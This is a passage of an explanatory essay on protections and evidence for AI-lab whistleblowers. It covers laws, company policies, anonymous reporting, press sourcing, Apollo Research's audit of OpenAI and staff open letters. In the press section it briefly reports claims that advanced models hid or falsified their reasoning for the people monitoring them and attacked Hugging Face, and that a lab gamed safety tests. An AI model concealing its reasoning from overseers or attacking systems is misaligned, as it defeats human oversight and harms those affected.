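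The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously and exchange messages with the Office afterwards. The tool makes reporting safer, but any right to compensation comes from the directive and the national laws that implement it. An engineer employed in San Francisco could probably use the tool but would struggle to bring a European retaliation claim against her employer.

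The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of the gap in US law. It would protect people who warn of what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that they could go to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and that workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of court.

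Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors, three Democrats and two fellow Republicans. The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

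The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Half of the bill's sponsors are Democrats, so somebody will probably reintroduce it, but AI staff can't rely on its protections now.

### What the companies promise

Until the law covers more, many employees depend on their company's own whistleblowing policy. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI and grades developers on safety, asked companies about these policies. Four answered in some detail, while the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer those questions.

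| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No | Partly, in a code of conduct | No |
| Does it accept anonymous reports? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but it specifies no technical protection |
| Does it cover safety concerns that break no rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
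| Does it protect reports to outsiders? | "Full" protection | "Full" protection | "Full" protection | Only reports to a regulator |
| Does it set deadlines for a response? | No | No answer | Yes, with an outcome within 90 days | No |
| Could contract clauses deter public disclosure? | Yes | No | Yes | No answer |

The companies described their own policies by choosing from broad options. OpenAI chose "full" protection for reports to outsiders, an option that included journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. But it added in a note that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies that enforce laws or regulations. The policy might therefore not cover an employee who relied on the table and went to a newspaper.

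OpenAI also told the Institute that it no longer has non-disparagement clauses in its employment or departure agreements, except where both sides agree not to criticise each other. It does have confidentiality clauses that could limit public statements, with exceptions for reports made internally or to regulators. If that is accurate, someone leaving today shouldn't face Kokotajlo's choice, but could still break a contract by describing a safety problem to a journalist.

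All four companies accept anonymous reports, but they differ in how they deal with retaliation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say that their policies set out penalties for people who retaliate, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have a documented procedure for investigating retaliation. xAI's policy has neither. None of the four said that its policy promises specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, for employees who suffer retaliation.

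## Checking and acting on a report from someone unnamed

SB 53 requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous reports, but the channel does little good if nobody can act on those reports. Suppose an employee leaves this message in her company's anonymous mailbox: "Someone signed off the containment test for the new model without running it." Without her name, the investigator can't call her to ask which test she meant, who signed it off or how she knows, so he has to search a large company with only that sentence to go on.

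### What a name gives an investigator

When a report is anonymous, the greatest loss is usually the ability to call the writer and ask questions. For example, she may think it obvious which containment test she means, although the company runs nine of them.

Her name would also help the investigator judge how she could know about the problem and what her motives might be. An engineer on the testing team may have seen the empty results folder, while a recruiter has probably heard about it from colleagues. Either might have a grudge against the manager who signed the form. Her motive hardly matters when he can check the logs to see whether the test ran. It matters much more if she says a manager privately told her to drop a finding, because he then has only her word against the manager's.

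An investigator who doesn't know who wrote a report can also expose her by accident. He might read her message aloud to her manager, who recognises the phrasing.

A two-way anonymous mailbox lets an investigator and an unnamed employee have much of the conversation they could have if she gave her name. The website gives her a random case number and a password without asking who she is. The investigator posts questions under that number, and she logs in later to answer them. People made unnamed reports long before such websites existed. In *Anonymity and Pseudonymity in Whistleblowing to the U.S. Office of Research Integrity*, Price (1998) reviewed how that office had handled allegations of scientific misconduct since 1989, including some from people who used a pseudonym. A pseudonym lets an investigator link letters from the same person, but he can't reply unless the writer also gives an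 address.

Even a good mailbox for anonymous reports fails if the reporter never logs in again. NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines, put the follow-up rate on anonymous reports at only 27% in 2023, according to JD Supra's *Workplace Whistleblowing*. The article attributes this to opportunities missed by organisations, but the rate would also be low if most reporters didn't come back.

An investigator's questions can narrow down who made the report. Asking "Were you in Thursday's meeting?" may reduce the candidates to six people. It is safer to ask "Which system would show that the test didn't run?", and the answer is more useful.

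Documents help because their value depends much less on who sent them. A test record with an empty results field is equally good evidence whether it comes from the manager's friend or enemy. But the company may log who opens the file, and a screenshot can show which account took it. If the investigator works for the company, the sender can say where the record is and let the investigator retrieve it. An outside investigator usually can't retrieve it, so the sender has to take the greater risk of sending a copy.

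He can also look for a second witness by asking everyone on the testing team the same questions as part of a routine review. That way, she can answer too without revealing that she wrote the message.

### Whether investigators believe unnamed reports

Experiments with people who handle fraud allegations suggest that a missing name makes a report less believable. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, Hunton and Rose (2010) gave 83 experienced members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, an allegation of false financial reporting by top executives. The directors found the allegation less credible when it came through an anonymous channel, and assigned fewer resources to investigating it. This result needs independent support because Bentley University concluded in 2014 that Hunton had fabricated data in two other papers,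 and journals later retracted more than 30 of his articles.

Some support comes from a study that involved Rose but not Hunton. *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) found that heads of internal audit and their deputies also rated anonymous reports as significantly less credible than named ones.

Guthrie and colleagues also varied how badly the allegation reflected on the auditors. When a report blamed substantial weaknesses in the company's internal controls, the auditors found it less credible but assigned more resources to checking it. So people may investigate a report they doubt if the subject worries them enough. The lower credibility ratings are still a warning for AI developers, where the people best qualified to assess a report about weak containment may be the ones who built the containment. *Study shows anonymous whistle-blowers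 less likely to be believed* (2010), the publisher's summary of Hunton and Rose's work, quotes Rose's recommendation that an independent body outside the company should run the investigation.

Two-way communication may remove much of the disadvantage of anonymity. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* describes an experiment in which anonymous reporters seemed less credible than named ones when communication went one way. When the investigator and the reporter could exchange messages, the difference in credibility was not statistically significant, though a real difference may still exist. Investigators also allocated similar resources to checking anonymous and named reports. This conflicts with Hunton and Rose's result, but the doubts about Hunton's record don't apply to this study.

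The researchers wrote the allegations used in these experiments, so the results don't show how often real unnamed reports are right. The large datasets on that come from hotline companies. In NAVEX's 2023 data, which cover 1.86 million reports, organisations substantiated (found enough evidence to confirm) 33% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. The gap may partly reflect how hard investigators looked. If they close unnamed reports sooner, they will confirm fewer of them, and the low rate will then seem to justify closing them sooner.

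A study of more than 2 million NAVEX reports from over 1,000 listed US companies found that second-hand reports were almost 50% more likely to be substantiated than first-hand ones, according to an article in CFO. This may be because many first-hand reports are about personal disputes, which are hard to prove. An investigator at an AI developer shouldn't dismiss a recruiter's report of a skipped test because she only heard about it at lunch, particularly if she can say who was talking.

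### What it costs to check more reports

In a hypothetical example, a company receives 40 named reports in a year and substantiates half of them. It then opens an anonymous channel, receives 60 more reports through it, and substantiates 30% of those.

| | Inquiries | Real problems found | Unfounded inquiries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named reports | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Unnamed reports | 60 | 18 | 42 |
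| Total | 100 | 38 | 62 |

The channel nearly doubles the number of real problems the company finds, but it also leads to 42 inquiries that confirm no problem, though a few of those reports may have been true but impossible to prove. If each inquiry takes three working days, the company spends 10 days on inquiries for each problem it finds through unnamed reports, compared with 6 for each problem it finds through named reports.

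Ten days of checking is easier to justify for discovering that nobody tested a model's containment than for discovering a padded expense claim. Checking can also harm innocent people. Questioning a manager's whole team about her honesty can damage her even if she has done nothing wrong, whereas searching a test log hurts nobody if the report is wrong. The company should therefore be readier to check a report from someone unnamed when it concerns a system than when it concerns somebody's character. It can also start with a check that takes an hour and continue only if that finds something.

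All this assumes that the 60 people would otherwise have kept quiet. Suppose instead that 20 of them would have given their names if there were no anonymous channel, and that investigators would have substantiated half of those reports. The company would then have found 30 problems in 60 inquiries without the channel, compared with 38 in 100 with it. The channel therefore adds 8 problems found for 40 more inquiries, or 15 days per additional problem. That is still worthwhile if the problems are serious, but a company shouldn't push people towards the anonymous channel when they are willing to give their names.

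### Removing the name after a phone call

Aviation has a long-standing system that gets the phone call and then gives up the name. Since 1976 NASA, the US space agency, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for the system but doesn't receive the names. A report goes through these steps:

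1. A pilot describes what happened, for example that she nearly landed on the wrong runway, and puts her name and phone number on a separate strip of the form.
2. An analyst reads the report and may call her to clarify it.
3. NASA removes the strip and returns it to her with a date stamp, as proof that she reported.
4. NASA takes out other identifying details and adds the account to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, it alerts the people who can fix it.

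The report is confidential until NASA removes the identifying strip. After that it is anonymous, as long as the remaining details don't reveal who the pilot is. The pilot also has a reason to report, because the FAA will usually waive the penalty if she broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

A version for AI developers could copy the separation of roles by having an outside body with no power to punish anyone take the calls. The date-stamped strip would also be useful because it would give the employee the same proof as leaving a dated copy with a lawyer.

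Removing identifying details from a report would work much less well at AI developers than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft into the same airports, so a report without a name, date or flight number can still be useful, and many pilots could have written it. Only a handful of people may be able to give an account of a particular AI training run, and leaving out the run, the model and the company would make the account too vague to act on.

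Pilots also report mainly to a regulator's partner about matters the regulator could punish, and the regulator has promised leniency. AI staff mostly fear their employer, and no regulator can promise leniency on the employer's behalf. Developers would have to make that promise themselves and agree that talking to the outside body doesn't breach a confidentiality agreement.

NASA collects reports to find recurring hazards and doesn't establish whether each one is true. Once the strip with the reporter's name is gone, its analysts can't ask further questions. That works for studying near misses, but an inquiry into one skipped test may need follow-up conversations with the person who reported it. A similar system for AI developers could keep the employee's name until the inquiry closes, or delete it and give the employee a two-way mailbox.

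### Unnamed sources in the press

A journalist can call a confidential source back, but readers have to take the journalist's word for who the source is. Two articles from autumn 2026 gave readers different reasons to trust the journalist about this.

Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). It relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

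The number of sources makes it very unlikely that one disgruntled person invented the dispute, but it doesn't show how common the view is. Some of the sources were outside the companies, and Mills doesn't say how many supported each claim. If eight of them had heard about a hidden chain of reasoning from the same colleague, they would count as one source for that claim. Mills cites no internal test result or message that would settle it.

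OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost, citing a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. In the quoted replies, neither spokesperson addressed how many staff think the models are too dangerous to release.

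The New York Times relied on fewer people but had better evidence for its September report, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The reporters had seen emails in which two employees warned top OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The employees sent these emails months before the models attacked Hugging Face. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

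An email sent before the attack shows that the warning was not hindsight. Two dozen people who said in September that they had seen the danger coming couldn't show this, even if they were honest, because memories change after a disaster. An email also records the wording and the recipients, so OpenAI could release the rest of the exchange if the quoted part was misleading.

The emails don't prove everything in the article. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the workers, who might not have known about a change on another team. Readers also haven't seen the emails, so they can't tell what the reporters left out.

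OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for them and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development. In the statements the Times quotes, he doesn't dispute the emails. His claim about immediate action conflicts with the account of Patrick Wardle, a researcher who said his team's report of a serious flaw languished until he contacted friends at the company. Because Wardle spoke under his own name, OpenAI can check its records of his report and answer him in detail.

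Withholding the two employees' names probably gives them little protection from the executives who received the emails. A source who shows a reporter a message she wrote should assume its recipients will recognise it. She would be safer if the reporter described a message that had gone to hundreds of people.

### Withholding the employer as well

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on AI risks that the US State Department had commissioned. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), the report's writers spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. They quoted some of the staff without giving their names or even their employers.

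One person described a lax approach to safety at an unspecified developer. Another feared that their employer, which expected to build a highly capable AI soon, couldn't contain it. The report also cites an expert with direct knowledge of one developer. This expert judged that the developer was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass them.

Leaving out the employer protects a speaker well when only a few people at each company could have made the remark. But then no company has to answer the criticism, because each could assume, or pretend, that it was about one of the others. A reader also can't tell whether the three concerns came from three companies or one. The containment warning seems prescient after the events of 2026, but nobody can credit the person who gave it or ask what their employer did about it.

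Fear of punishment was only one reason for the secrecy. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of the people expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. Legal protection against dismissal wouldn't solve that problem. An interviewer could partly solve it by publishing the concerns without naming the employer and, if the speaker agrees, giving the employer's name to an official who can investigate.

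### Apollo's rule at OpenAI

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, should be better placed than a journalist to check what staff say. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo to work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or there is independent proof.

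Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a monitor was off for part of a training run. The assessor can look for a gap in the monitoring records. If he finds one, Apollo can publish the finding. If he doesn't have the right records, he can ask OpenAI to attest that the engineer's claim is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish the claim, but it can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms Zvi quotes. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

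Requiring corroboration is reasonable, and a careful newspaper would want it too. But OpenAI controls much of the evidence that could corroborate a claim, and can also refuse to confirm it. Readers learn little from a refusal, because OpenAI could decline to attest to a claim that was false, true but secret, or merely embarrassing. Readers would learn more if OpenAI had to state whether the claim was false or was true but secret, and had to let Apollo see the evidence.

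The arrangement also gives staff little anonymity from their employer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI selects which employees the assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations must go on record and that the assessors work on OpenAI's equipment. A request for attestation could therefore reveal the engineer, since OpenAI would learn what was said and could look up who had talked to Apollo that week.

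OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argued that outsiders need interviews with staff to find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Reading it would let them notice a concern without an employee having to approach them.

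How much Apollo can establish independently depends on what else OpenAI lets it see, which the two were disputing in early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He said that the assessors had transcripts, monitors and contact with staff for OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae, neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. If Meinke is right, Apollo will depend on OpenAI to confirm what an engineer tells it about any other run.

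## What staff open letters show about who gives a name

Readers of an open letter need only believe that its signers hold an opinion; they don't have to establish what happened in a training run. If signers can withhold their names, the list also shows how many did. AI staff have published at least three such letters since 2024. About half the signers of the first two withheld their names, compared with about a quarter of those who signed the third. The drop is weak evidence that staff have become less afraid of their employers, because the letters differed in many other ways.

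### What each letter asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2024, asked AI companies to accept four principles. The companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and they would support a culture of open criticism. They would give staff a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns inside and outside the company. They would not retaliate against anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. In return, the signers accepted that staff should try the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed.

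The letter doesn't define "verifiably anonymous", but the phrase presumably means that employees could check for themselves that nobody can identify them. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. A company hotline meets only part of the request unless staff can test its anonymity and use it to reach a regulator.

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", from February 2026, asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing the US military's demands over surveillance and autonomous killing. It had just over 450 signers, almost 400 of them from Google, at the time of Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The article reported that roughly half of them had given their names. The proportion may be different among the hundreds who signed later.

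"Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, asked the US government, rather than the signers' employers, to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

| Letter | Who had to act | Signers counted | Unnamed |
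| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A Right to Warn" (June 2024) | AI companies | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" (February 2026) | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Just over 450 | About half |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | The US government | 1,134 | 267 (24%) |

The oldest and smallest of these letters gives the best evidence that staff withhold their names out of fear. Eleven of its 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees withheld their names, while five of the seven former employees gave theirs. If current employment made no difference, there would be only about a 5% chance that all four would be among the six unnamed OpenAI signers. The signers also wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

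Signing by name did not end every signer's career in the industry. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed in 2024 as former OpenAI employees, appear on the 2026 list as Anthropic staff. But people who expected to find another job easily may have been more willing to sign by name.

### Unnamed signers by employer

akrolsmir's plain-text copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list gives an employer even for unnamed signers. The table shows the number of lines marked "Anonymous" for each company, and that number divided by the company's total at the top of the same copy. The last column is the number of named signers divided by the company's headcount, which Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn and Zvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

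| Employer | Signers | Unnamed | Unnamed share | Named signers as a share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 2.6% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.2% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | No headcount given |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | No headcount given |

The headcounts are rough. Trask's figure of about 10,200 for Google and DeepMind can't cover the whole company, since Axios puts the workforce of Google's parent, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000. But the Google signers include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud. Meta's share also depends on few people, and would rise by five points if three of its named signers had withheld their names.

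The count treats anyone listed under a pseudonym as named. One OpenAI employee appears only as "Roon", the name he uses online. He wrote that he signed with his real name but that the organisers preferred the pseudonym, so the list doesn't always show the name a signer gave.

### Why the unnamed share is a poor measure of fear

The share of signers who withheld their names may be a poor measure of how much they feared their employer. Google's share was about twice OpenAI's, although OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity. Google's signers may have been more afraid even so, but Anthropic's figure is also hard to explain by fear of the employer. Its chief executive and several co-founders signed, and the company publicly supported the letter, yet 128 of its employees withheld their names. Few of them can have expected Anthropic to punish them for agreeing with its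 chief executive.

Signers who withheld their names may have wanted to avoid journalists, online abuse or trouble with a future employer. Some signers of the February letter may have feared the government more than their employer. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had just threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing the same demands, and an engineer on a work visa might well want to stay off a public list of people who opposed him.

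What a letter asks for probably has a large effect on whether staff give their names. Engadget's rounded figures imply about 225 unnamed signers in February, of whom at most about 50 could have worked at OpenAI. So between 44% and 56% of the Google signers withheld their names then, compared with 35% in July. The February letter asked Google to turn down a powerful customer, and the July letter asked nothing of Google. The signers were not all the same people, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the request.

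Support from company leaders could also make staff more willing to give their names, but the signatures only partly fit this explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the July letter, whereas Meta declined to comment and Google had not responded when Gold (2026) wrote *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Google had the highest share of unnamed signatories, but Meta's share was about the same as OpenAI's, perhaps because Meta's chief scientist had signed. Many people also signed before they could have read their company's public response.

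In February, too, some leaders were sympathetic. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had voiced support for Anthropic's position before more than 100 Google AI employees sent him a separate letter, according to The Decoder. But about half the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" still withheld their names. Support from a chief scientist may not reassure an engineer whose own manager wants the military contract.

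The result also depends on whom the organisers reached. Zvi thought the July effort had concentrated on more senior staff, who are harder to replace and so have less reason to withhold their names. If the letter reached OpenAI's staff through research leads and Google's through a large mailing list, Google would have more unnamed signers even if both groups were equally afraid.

Severe fear can even lower the unnamed share. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees who agree with a letter. At the first, 60 sign with their names and 40 without, so the unnamed share is 40%. At the second, staff are so much more afraid that 70 don't sign at all, since even an unnamed signer may have to prove to an organiser where she works. Another 24, mostly well-known researchers, sign with their names and 6 without, so the unnamed share is only 20%.

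The last column of the table is a useful check for this reason. Anthropic had a higher unnamed share than OpenAI, but the proportion of its staff who signed by name was nearly three times as large. An analyst who looked only at the unnamed shares would probably conclude that Anthropic's staff were more reluctant to speak.

### People who did not sign

About 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the evening it came out, according to Trask's figures. The other 96% include people who disagreed, people who agreed but were afraid, and people who never saw it. The signatures show that people at rival companies agreed and many of them were senior, but they can't show a consensus among staff. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, nevertheless told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" on the letter's point.

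The signers disagreed about a lot. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. All three are among the 1,134 people who signed the same sentence, and most signers left no comment showing which of these views was closest to their own.

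### How named signatures can bring in more

People often hide an opinion until they see that enough others share it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what you want because of how others might react. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people had privately opposed their governments, but each saw only that the others kept quiet.

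A small difference in who goes first can then change the outcome completely. Suppose that 100 employees all privately want their company to delay a model:

1. Five will sign a letter by name whatever anyone else does.
2. Ten more will sign once they see five names.
3. Another 25 will sign once they see 15.
4. The remaining 60 will sign once they see 40.

All 100 end up signing. But if one of the first five is on holiday, the list stops at four names, and the company may conclude that hardly anyone objects, even though the employees' opinions are the same.

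Some organisers and signers had this effect in mind. "We Will Not Be Divided" argued that the Pentagon's attempt to divide the companies would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". It gave its purpose as creating "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece (2026), *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter because it would help to establish "common knowledge", which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it.

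An unnamed signature does less to encourage hesitant colleagues. It can show an OpenAI engineer that someone else at the company agrees with her, but not whether that person is her manager or a new hire. The 58 lines reading "Anonymous — OpenAI" might even discourage her, because they suggest that 58 colleagues saw some reason to withhold their names.

The February letter's growth fits Kuran's account. It had just over 200 signers on its first Thursday, more than 450 soon afterwards and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). The July letter grew much less after its launch, from 1,134 signers to the 1,324 that Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, reported in early August. But the July organisers had collected most of their signatures before publishing, so any chain reaction could have happened earlier. Both letters were also in the news, and some late signers may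 not have heard of them before. An organiser could separate these effects by showing a random half of invited staff the names collected so far, and the rest only the total.

### Signing by name to conform

Preference falsification can also add names to a letter, when people sign something they don't believe because their colleagues have. In 1977, for example, Czechoslovakia's communist government organised a public declaration against the dissidents of Charter 77, and many artists signed because they feared losing their work.

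At OpenAI in November 2023, not signing a staff letter probably exposed an employee more than signing it did. The board had just dismissed Altman, and the signers told the directors to reinstate him and resign, saying they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft. Tech Monitor reported 505 signatures from a staff of 700. By the next day, at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed, or 94%, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023).

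If those signatures all carried names, anyone with a staff directory could have worked out which 45 or so people had not signed. Altman seemed quite likely to return, so an employee who had doubts about him would have had good reason to sign. An employee who didn't sign in July 2026 would have been much less exposed. Even at Anthropic, where the highest proportion signed, about nine in ten people did not, and anyone whose name was missing could have been one of the 128 unnamed signers.

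Several reports describe pressure to sign. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises a Business Insider article in which some employees said they had felt pressured. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had helped to dismiss Altman but then signed the letter against his own board. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that staff had increasingly pressed him over the weekend to change his position. Helen Toner, another director, later attributed the staff's support for Altman to fear of what might happen to those who opposed him (Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*).

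None of these reports shows how many people signed under pressure. Sohail's account is second-hand, and Toner was one of the people the signatories told to resign. Many employees probably wanted Altman back, and they also had money at stake. According to Sohail, the crisis threatened a plan to let staff sell their shares. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars depended on the outcome. Investors had an interest too, and a writer for Fortune (2023) understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter.

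The threat to leave was partly insincere. Employees told Business Insider that the move to Microsoft was a bluff, and one said that nobody wanted to work there. Hundreds of people signed their names to the threat, which put pressure on the board. But many of them may not have meant to carry it out, so the signatures are poor evidence of how many would have left.

The July letter could also have attracted some conformists. A junior researcher might sign to please a chief executive whose name is at the top, or because everyone else on her team of ten has signed. If an anonymous survey of the same staff found far fewer people supporting the letter's request than had signed it by name, conformity would be a likely explanation.

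### What fewer people might have signed

In a 2025 forum discussion, a Google DeepMind researcher said he would be very surprised if more than 50 of the thousands of staff at AI developers would publicly say that they would rather everyone stopped, including their own company. A year later, the July letter had more than 1,100 signers, but this doesn't prove him wrong, because the letter asked for much less. People could sign it whether they wanted an immediate slowdown or hoped that nobody would ever need one.

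The letter's wording helped make this possible. Zvi, who supports the letter, thinks many people would not have signed if it had used the word "stop". Nate Soares of MIRI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, called the letter progress but objected to "weasel" words such as "pace" and "may need". He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Both are probably right. The milder wording brought in people whose names carry weight with a government, but it left readers unable to tell how many signers would have accepted Soares's version.

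To test whether fear leads staff to withhold their names, a future letter could list several requests, from building the tools for a slowdown to stopping development now, and let people sign each one with or without a name. If 1,000 people signed the mildest request and 40 the strongest, readers would see how support changed with the request, which a single total can't show. They could also see whether people who gave their names for the mild request withheld them for the strong one. That would be better evidence of fear than a comparison between different letters, because the signers, their employers and the date would be the same.

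## Consent, and taking back a statement made by name

When someone signs a letter by name, her signature may stay online for years. In that time she may change her mind, move to another company or come under pressure from her employer. A filmed interview exposes her more than a signature does, because it also shows her face and lets an editor choose which of her remarks people hear.

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the abilities and motives of AI systems, published filmed interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the website frominside.ai. It had recorded 22. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges on the site that the sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something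 to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. The median answer was 10% in a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which also asked about permanent, severe harm to humanity's prospects. Nanda's figure is close to that median, and Irving's is far above it. But only about a tenth of the people contacted for the survey responded, so its sample could be skewed too.

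SMARTmania describes how Palisade chose its participants, but not whether they approved the edited videos or can have them taken down. Viewers would benefit from knowing both. If Irving approved the final cut, leaving out any qualification was his own choice. Otherwise, an editor may have removed it. It is also unclear why ten interviews are unpublished. Palisade may plan to release them later or may have found them dull, or some participants may have pulled out. Palisade could clear this up by publishing how many interviews were held back for each reason.

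### What people agree to

Consent to a public statement covers its wording, what appears beside the speaker's name, who is likely to see the statement and what others may do with it later.

The wording of a statement can also change after people sign it. *Space Science is for Everyone* (2025) is an open letter dated 6 February 2025. Its organisers altered a passage about employee resource groups the next day, so people who had signed on the first day had their names under a passage they might never have read. The organisers provided a form for editing or removing a signature, but signers would use it only if they heard about the change. It would be safer to email all signers before changing the text.

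"Pacing the Frontier" lists an employer beside each name. According to the letter's website, the comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views. A signer should still expect some readers, including her manager, to connect her opinion with her employer.

Interviews give the editor more control over what is published. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that in the Palisade series, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of what she says because the lab pays her. An editor who cut only that remark would have misrepresented her, even with the rest of her words unchanged.

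For staff who speak by name, the audience is the hardest thing to foresee. Few people writing a resignation notice could imagine an audience as large as Jacob Coxon's. Irving's coin-toss estimate soon appeared in Czech and Italian articles. If he asked Palisade to take down his video, both articles would still include the estimate.

### Why a published name can't be recalled

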